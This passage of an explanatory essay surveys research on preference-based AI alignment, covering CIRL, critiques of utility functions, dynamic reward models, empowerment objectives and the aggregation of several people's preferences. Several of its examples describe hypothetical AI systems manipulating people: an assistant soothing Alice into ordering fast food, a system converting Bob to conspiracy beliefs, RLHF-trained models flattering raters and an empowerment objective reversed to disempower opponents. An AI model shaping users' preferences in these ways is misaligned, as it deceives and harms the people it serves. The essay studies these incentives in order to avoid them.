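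A CIRL robot could ask such questions if it had a better human model. Inverse reward design already treats a stated reward as reliable only for the situations its designer had in mind, but it assumes that the designer has a true reward for every other situation too. Someone who has never imagined being rich and despised may form a view of it only when the robot asks, and the wording of the question may affect that view. The robot would then be helping to create the preferences it is supposed to discover. The slot-machine model of a person learning what they like doesn't cover this case, because the machines' average payouts are fixed before anybody plays.

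### Standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target. They use the word "preferentist" for approaches to alignment that rely on some or all of these assumptions:

- People act, at least roughly, to satisfy preferences that a utility function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, so designers should build and analyse AI systems on that basis.
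- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

CIRL relies on the first three. Expected utility theory explains how to satisfy a preference but not whether the preference is acceptable. If an angry user wants to hurt someone, learning that preference more accurately doesn't make it right to help.

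The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role. A system with one narrow job would follow the standards for that job, and a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. As the paper describes it, a good assistant:

- does not claim to be certain about what the user wants;
- accepts that some choices are hard, and helps the user make an informed decision without declaring one option best;
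- respects the values behind a request, and lets them develop without manipulating them;
- respects other people, and may refuse to harm them.

The user's preferences still matter, but as information the assistant needs to do its job well. This view changes when the assistant should leave a decision to the user. The kitchen robot stops asking once it is confident, but a good assistant might leave a choice of career to the user even if it could predict the outcome, because making that choice is not part of its role.

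Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than saying what they would want as users, so the model learns an approximate standard. This is a fair description of the raters' task, but using standards doesn't remove the reward function, because developers still turn the judgements into a single score and train the model to maximise it.

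Standards can conflict, just as values can. If a user wants to give up a secure job for a risky career, respecting their autonomy may conflict with protecting their interests. The ideal of a good assistant doesn't determine how much weight each should get. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that society will have to settle the standards collectively. They present their paper as a research agenda rather than a decisive argument for any one claim.

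One part of the agenda gives incomplete preferences to the machine itself. A designer might try to avoid a single reward function by giving an assistant a separate one for each task. Suppose it can earn a reward of 10 for ordering groceries and 4 for completing a tax return. If it maximises the total, it has an incentive to persuade the user to forget about taxes and order more groceries. To remove this incentive, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapt an idea from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The assistant would compare two courses of events only if the user set the same tasks at the same times in both. It would then try to do the tax return well, but would not prefer to be asked to do something else. How to build this into large systems remains unclear.

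### Can others exploit someone without a utility function?

The main theoretical defence of utility functions is that agents without one can end up worse off by their own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if its preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: it can rank any two lotteries or count them as equally good.
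- *Transitivity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: its preferences change gradually as the probabilities change.
- *Independence*: its preference between A and B stays the same if both come with the same chance of some third outcome.

Incomplete preferences break the first condition, and a strict priority for shutdown breaks the third.

*Coherence arguments* are meant to show that agents should meet such conditions. The best known is the *money pump*. Suppose the person in the career example has the better-paid legal job, with scores of 9 and 4. Someone offers to exchange it for music, with scores of 4 and 8. Neither job scores higher on both functions, so they may accept. They are then offered the original, lower-paid legal job, with scores of 8 and 3, in exchange for music, and may accept again. They now have a job that is worse on both functions than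 the one they started with. If they pay to get the better-paid job back, they have lost money through a series of exchanges that each seemed reasonable. Someone who maximised a single utility function that ranked the better-paid legal job above the lower-paid one would never accept both exchanges.

Thornley replies that the person can avoid this by never accepting any option worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up better-paid law for music, they would refuse ordinary law. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a proof by Petersen shows that this kind of rule protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. The rule requires the person to remember their past options but not to rank the two careers.

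Other replies appeal to what choosing involves. Broome suggests that choosing music over a good legal career includes choosing it over any worse legal career. People can still change their minds, but they have to disown their earlier decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a career usually goes well only if someone commits to it, so the reasons for choosing either career are also reasons against switching back and forth.

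These replies are convincing, but an agent that follows Thornley's rule may come to look like a utility maximiser. Someone who gives up better-paid law for music and then refuses ordinary law acts as if they preferred music to both. A robot could fit a single utility function to this behaviour by giving security a weight below 4/9. But if the first exchange had gone the other way, the same person's choices would have fitted a different weight. The fitted function would partly reflect the order of offers the person happened to receive, and a robot that used it to choose their next career would be treating it as better evidence of their preferences than it is.

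Even if all the replies failed, the money pump would show only that people with incomplete preferences are vulnerable to exploitation, not that people's preferences are complete. That vulnerability might be a reason for an assistant to complete its user's preferences, but the assistant could also protect the user by remembering which offers they had turned down.

### Where a reward function is close enough

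Russell could answer some of the criticism with his broad definition of preferences. He defines them as rankings of whole futures, so they can cover keeping a promise, treating people fairly or caring about a stranger's children. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list his work among approaches that aim only at people's preferences about their own lives, which seems to conflict with this definition.

A broad definition doesn't make preferences complete, though. A person who can't rank two careers probably can't rank two complete futures that contain them. A broad definition also makes preferences harder to write down compactly, and compactness is largely what makes reward functions useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a list of comparisons between whole histories of the universe would take an enormous amount of space and give little guidance in new situations.

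An assistant for narrow tasks may need only a compact approximation of human preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people buying groceries or planning a trip are usually willing to weigh quality against price or comfort against time. A single number can then represent their preferences well enough, and an assistant confined to such tasks can do only limited damage if the number is slightly wrong. The Minecraft assistant is a good example, because its users had a blueprint to follow and every block was either right or wrong.

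A defender can add that choosing between unranked options is never a mistake in the ordinary sense. If neither music nor law is the better career for someone, a robot that picks law hasn't given them a worse one, and it has done nothing wrong if a choice is justified whenever no alternative is better. This is a good reason not to worry about which of two unranked meals a robot cooks. The argument is less reassuring for careers, because people want to make such decisions themselves, and a widely used assistant could push many undecided people in the same direction.

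An assistant could use the small-improvement argument to tell these cases apart. If a small discount is enough to decide between two brands of coffee, the person valued them about equally, and a reward function can represent that preference. If a small pay rise doesn't settle the choice between law and music, the assistant should present the options and let the person decide.

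## What if preferences change, or people disagree?

Someone who chooses music over law may wish ten years later that they had become a lawyer, and their family may have preferred law all along. The 2016 game models neither the change nor the disagreement, because θ stays fixed throughout and there is only one human.

### When the robot can change what people want

A person's preferences can change for reasons unrelated to the robot. They might stop liking coffee, and the robot then has to notice and adapt. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved learning guarantees for this case, provided that the players' actions don't affect which preference comes next.

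The problem is harder when the robot's actions affect what people want. In *Human Compatible*, Russell warns that for a machine built to satisfy people's future preferences, changing those preferences may be easier than satisfying the ones people already have. A machine that maximises reward over time could do this without ill will, because its actions can alter people's tastes and some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

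Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks for fast food. The assistant's training rewarded future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her health worries works better than nagging her to eat well, so it helps her order the food and feel fine about it. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the original instruction.

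### A model in which θ moves

To study such cases, Carroll and his co-authors, who include Russell, define a *dynamic reward MDP*, or DR-MDP:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Here θ is the person's whole cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they judge an action, such as beliefs and moods. S is the set of states, Θ is the set of possible values of θ, and A is the set of the AI system's actions. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is new. It gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together.

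The model also assumes that the system knows every reward function in Θ and how its actions change θ, which is far more than a CIRL robot knows. Any remaining difficulty therefore cannot be due to the system's ignorance of what people want.

Each reward function can score any step, even one at which the person had a different θ. For example, a sober person can have firm views about what an assistant should do for them when they are drunk. A designer has to decide which reward function's scores count.

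In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a believer by the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob gives 10 to each step at which the system leaves him alone and −100 to each step at which it shows him conspiracy theories. Bob the believer gives −100 and 100. If Bob starts in his natural state and the system does the same thing for three steps, the totals are:

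| Who does the scoring | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

In the second row, natural Bob scores the first conspiracy theory at −100, but the believer then scores the next two at 100 each. With only two steps, converting Bob would total 0 and leaving him alone would total 20, so the system would leave him alone. Over any longer period, converting him scores higher. If Bob at the end does the scoring, converting him scores higher even when there is only one step.

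Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, while believer Bob wants it to always show them.

### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In their second test case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He won't act on this ambition unless his AI assistant motivates him, and if he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

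| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Convert | Leave alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Convert | Encourage until the last step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been at each step without the system | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how θ evolves | Leave alone | Leave alone |
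| Myopic | The present person, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged | One θ that the designer selects | Depends on the θ | Depends on the θ |
| ParetoUD | Every θ the person could reach | Leave alone | Leave alone |

A system scored by Bob's initial preferences gains nothing from making him easier to please. But if Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will win him back if he starts to have doubts. Retraining it every month may not help, because Bob the believer will ask for more of the same each time. Scoring by initial preferences can also cause the preference changes it was meant to prevent. Derek's initial preferences favour a life as a poet, so the assistant pushes him into it, and keeps encouraging him even after he comes to dislike every day of it.

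The constrained objective avoids both outcomes by ruling out all influence. That would make it useless for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, since people use these in order to change.

ParetoUD, Carroll and his co-authors' own proposal, permits influence under a strict condition. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if it scores at least as high as the system doing nothing under every θ the person could reach. ParetoUD picks an unambiguously desirable policy that no other such policy can improve on under one θ without doing worse under another. This guarantees that no version of the person would be better off without the system. But a single version's objection rules out a policy, so in cases like Bob's and Derek's the system can only do nothing.

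Some existing methods resemble objectives in the table. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time uses something like the real-time objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF for language models is closer to the final objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. These correspondences are rough. The paper's tiny invented examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail with real users.

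Another possible remedy is to make the system more short-sighted. This works for Bob, whose conversion takes more than two steps to yield a net benefit. It fails for clickbait, which wins a click immediately but loses the reader's trust later. A system must plan more than one step ahead to take that loss into account, so a one-step planner will serve the clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

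### Could better preferences settle the matter?

A designer who treats θ as part of the state, and uses one reward function that makes what Bob wants depend on his condition, still has to decide which Bob scores each step. If it is the Bob who exists at the time, this is the same as the real-time objective.

A defender of the real-time objective could say that natural Bob gave the wrong number. If he really hated the idea of becoming a believer, he should have scored it at −1,000, which would outweigh several later steps at 100. But the believer could then raise his own score, and this could go on forever. Adding their scores makes sense only if both use the same scale, and nothing in the model guarantees that they do.

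A third case is the most difficult. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and his co-authors give this case the same numbers and transitions as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but no rule that uses only the mathematics can recommend one without the other.

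The difference has to come from information that the model leaves out. In *Human Compatible*, Russell suggests one source, people's *meta-preferences* about how their preferences change. Diana might approve in general of a trainer who gets her moving, while Bob might reject any process that works by telling him falsehoods. A DR-MDP can express such attitudes only indirectly, and Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that a reward function can score the change from one θ to another. This would distinguish Bob's case from Diana's if their meta-preferences were stable. But a system that can change what Bob believes about vaccines can presumably also change what he thinks about being persuaded, and then we would have to choose between his meta-preferences before and after the change.

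Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often do an acceptable job of helping friends whose wishes are changing, without any theory of how to weigh a person's earlier self against their later one. That is a fair reason to expect that acceptable assistants are possible, but it leaves open what a designer should train one to maximise.

### Keeping people's options open

A robot could avoid choosing between present and future preferences by not estimating preferences. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to increase a person's *empowerment*, which is roughly how much the person's actions affect what happens later. If the assistant helps Alice keep the choice between salad and fast food next year, it has helped her whichever she wants by then.

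They measure empowerment with *mutual information*, written I, which is how much better someone could predict the future if they knew the person's action. The assistant maximises

E = Σ γᵗ · I(aᴴₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ),

where sₜ is the current state, aᴴₜ is the person's action and s⁺ is a state at some random later time. For example, suppose someone in the kitchen is equally likely to reach for the coffee or the tea, and gets whichever they reach for. Knowing their action then settles which of two equally likely drinks they will have, which is 1 bit of information. If a chair blocks the tea cupboard and they end up with coffee either way, their action predicts nothing and the information is 0. The assistant therefore moves the chair, without knowing or caring which drink the person prefers.

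In practice, the assistant learns to make two predictions of future states, one that uses the person's latest action and one that doesn't. Its reward is the difference between them.

Myers and his co-authors also prove a link between empowerment and ordinary reward. They assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational with reliability β, that every state is reachable, and that the person's goal is equally likely to be any state. For γ close enough to 1, the person's average reward over all possible goals is then at least (e/β)·√E, where E is the empowerment and e is about 2.718. Quadrupling the empowerment doubles this minimum. Because the minimum applies to the average, it guarantees little for a person with one particular goal.

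The experiments used two simulated tasks. In the first, a simulated human had to cross a grid while the assistant moved obstacles. With two obstacles, the new method did about as well as AvE, an earlier empowerment method, but learned more slowly. With five or more it did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The second task was the cooking game Overcooked, with a program trained to imitate players in the human's place. The average scores were:

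| Kitchen layout | New method | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant had learned to follow the human's lead. In one game, it waited for the human to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another, even though it could have finished a soup sooner by filling a second pot that was nearly full.

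The new method came first in all three kitchens, though no real people took part. However, the reward-inference assistant barely beat the random one in the first kitchen and did much worse in the third, so it was a weak baseline. An assistant that infers goals well, as AssistanceZero did in Minecraft, would be a more informative comparison.

Empowerment can also conflict with what a person wants. Myers and colleagues point out that a family with a new baby has fewer choices of holiday, and nobody would want an assistant that discouraged people from having children for that reason. Marriage, a mortgage or years of clarinet training would raise the same problem, since a commitment is valuable partly because it closes off alternatives.

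The formula also depends on how varied the person's behaviour is, because it measures the influence of what they actually do. In the unblocked kitchen, the score is only about 0.47 bits for someone who takes coffee nine times in ten and 0 for someone who always takes it, though both are still free to have tea. An assistant could therefore raise its score by making someone's preference less settled, which would mean influencing preferences after all.

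Somebody has to decide whom the assistant should empower, because moving an obstacle out of one person's way may put it in another's. Myers and colleagues also warn that reversing the sign of the objective would produce a tool for making a chosen person, such as a political opponent, as powerless as possible.

### Adding up what people want

In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses two unsatisfactory robots to discuss how a machine should handle the preferences of more than one person. A robot loyal only to its owner would harm strangers whenever this helped the owner. A robot that gave everyone's preferences equal weight might leave its owner's dinner unmade to help people elsewhere who needed help more urgently. Russell nevertheless starts from the second idea. He proposes that machines should weigh the preferences of everyone their actions affect, and then looks for ways to deal with the consequences.

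The mathematical support comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences and the robot's choices on their behalf all meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that everybody agrees on the probabilities. Suppose also that the robot is indifferent between two options whenever all the people are. Then the robot must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

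A small example shows why other rules fail. A robot can either give two people something worth 5 each or toss a coin to decide which of them gets something worth 10. Each person expects 5 either way, so both are indifferent. A robot that scored each outcome by the worse-off person's utility would give the first option a 5 and the coin toss a 0, because one person always ends up with nothing. It would insist on the first option even though neither person minded. A robot that adds utilities gives both options 10. Critics can reply that the first robot is right to insist, because an equal result is fairer even if nobody objected beforehand. People who hold this view reject one of Harsanyi's conditions.

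The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be, and behaviour alone can't supply them. Suppose a robot makes one pot of a hot drink a day for an office of three, with these utilities:

| | Cocoa | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Ben | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Cal | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| **Total** | 25 | 19 | 17 |

With equal weights, the robot makes cocoa. But if we multiply all Cal's numbers by ten, he still makes the same choices in every situation, while the totals become 79, 100 and 107, so the robot makes tea. This is the same problem we had with Bob's two selves. To decide between the two tables, the robot needs to know whether Cal cares ten times as much about his drinks as the others do, or just uses bigger numbers.

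The office could avoid comparing strengths of preference by voting. But two of the three prefer coffee to cocoa, two prefer tea to coffee, and two prefer cocoa to tea, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method that uses only people's rankings can always produce a consistent overall ranking, respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives and avoid making one person a dictator. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to Harsanyi's sum, because the sum uses strengths of preference as well as rankings, so its users have to find some way to compare those strengths between people.

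Harsanyi's condition that everybody agrees on the probabilities also fails in practice. Russell discusses a result by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that drops this condition. Suppose Ann thinks that rain tomorrow has a probability of 0.8, Ben thinks 0.2, and the robot starts by giving them equal weight. Both will welcome a plan that favours whoever turns out to be right, since each expects to be that person. If it rains, Ann's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so after rescaling she has 80% of the influence and he has 20%. Over the years, such a robot would give more and more weight to the preferences of people who forecast well. Everyone agreed to this in advance, but those who lose influence may think poor forecasting is a strange reason to neglect them.

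Some preferences are about other people's lives. If Ben enjoys Ann's disappointment, a robot that simply adds up everyone's preferences would treat his pleasure as a reason to disappoint her. Russell is willing to give such motives less weight or none. Envy is harder to deal with than malice, because many ordinary wants, such as wanting a better house than the neighbours have, are partly wants to be ahead of somebody. Removing them all would leave the robot with an incomplete picture of what people prefer, and designers would have to choose what to leave out.

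### People who mislead the robot

A person alone with a CIRL robot has no reason to mislead it, but this changes when the robot serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for multiple humans with different payoffs. In its "bandit apprentice" game, each human first chooses among some options and receives the payoff while the robot watches. The robot then chooses for everyone, trying to maximise the sum of their payoffs.

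The office can play a simple version. On the first morning, each person makes their own drink. The robot can see only these choices, so from then on it makes the most popular drink, picking at random if drinks tie. If everyone makes their favorite drink, all three tie, and Ann can expect (10 + 0 + 7)/3, or about 5.7 a day. If she makes tea instead, the robot sees two votes for tea and makes it every day, giving her 7 a day.

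To pretend that she prefers tea, Ann has to drink tea instead of cocoa on the first morning. This loses her 3, and she gains about 1.3 on each later day. She therefore does better to be honest if the robot will make drinks for only two days, but to mislead it if it will make them for three or more. If she misleads it, the office as a whole gets 17 a day instead of an average of about 20.

Demonstrations therefore have an advantage over questionnaires, since a person who gives a false demonstration has to live with the wrong drink, while a false answer on a form has no such consequence. Fickinger and colleagues explore how far this penalty reduces the incentive to mislead. As the example suggests, the protection is weakest when the robot will act for a long time on what it learned, which is also when the most is at stake. Fickinger and colleagues also propose a method in which people share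 control of a system, so that it infers their preferences while acting for their common benefit.

Voters have long used Ann's trick, and it needs no special malice. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that it is almost unavoidable. If a procedure involves no chance, has three or more possible outcomes and has to work whatever people's preferences are, then either one person dictates the result or someone's best move sometimes depends on what the others do. In the second case, people can gain by guessing the others' moves, as Ann did.

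A few months later, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) described a way round this obstacle in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*. People again work first and earn something from their work, and then the robot acts to increase the sum of their payoffs. If the robot infers preferences in a way they call sufficiently "collegial", each person does best by demonstrating their own preferences honestly, no matter what the others do. There is no dictator, and the robot can still choose among more than two outcomes. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem, which is about procedures that must handle every possible set of preferences. Designers can sometimes get honest demonstrations by choosing the setting carefully, though the result leaves open how many real settings would qualify.

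### When no ranking fits everyone's judgement

Harsanyi's approach gives the robot a complete ranking of outcomes. Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), argued that a machine making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have one. He relied on theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. An example in the spirit of Parfit's work compares three possible worlds:

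- In the first, 1,000 people have excellent lives, each worth 100.
- In the second, the same people have lives worth 101, and another 999,000 people have lives worth 0.5.
- In the third, a million people have lives worth 1.

The second world seems better than the first, because everyone in the first is better off in the second and the extra people have lives worth living. The third seems better than the second, because everyone in it is equally well off and its total is higher (1,000,000 rather than 600,500). Yet many people are sure that the first is better than the third, in which every life is barely worth living. These three judgements form a circle, like the office's votes, so no complete ranking can fit all three.

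Eckersley proposed turning such impossibility theorems into "uncertainty theorems". A machine could have a partial ordering, meaning incomplete preferences, or it could spread its confidence over several complete rankings. In the second case, the theorems set a minimum on how unsure it must be. In the example, each complete ranking agrees with at most two of the three judgements, so the machine's confidence in the three judgements can add up to at most 2. It can be two-thirds confident in each, or certain of two with no confidence in the third, but it can't be 90% confident in all three.

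No observation can remove this uncertainty, because the judgements themselves conflict. The uncertainty also changes little if the machine still maximises expected reward, since averaging the rankings produces another complete ranking, just as averaging the scores for security and artistry did. To benefit from Eckersley's proposal, a machine would need a different rule for acting, such as going ahead only when all its rankings agree and otherwise asking people to decide.

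That rule is ParetoUD applied to moral views instead of to one person's possible selves, and it has the same weakness. The more views the machine has to satisfy, the less it is allowed to do, and doing nothing can harm people who need help. The proposal makes most sense for decisions that can wait and that a legitimate human institution could make instead.

### Why changing preferences are the harder problem

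Disagreement is the better understood of the two problems. Arrow, Harsanyi and Gibbard proved which attractive properties conflict, so a designer can at least know which ones a given method lacks. Societies also have long experience of making collective decisions without unanimity. Preferences that change independently of the machine are now fairly well understood too, at least in the simple repeated games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analysed in 2026. For preferences that a machine can influence, researchers have a clear description of the problem and a list of objectives that fail.

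Carroll and colleagues note that a person's successive selves resemble a group of voters, to whom the same theory might apply, but they also point out that the machine's actions can change the preferences it is supposed to combine. Ann, Ben and Cal all exist whatever the robot makes, and any of them can complain about the cocoa. Whether Bob ever becomes a believer depends on the system, and if he does, the earlier Bob who would have complained no longer exists.
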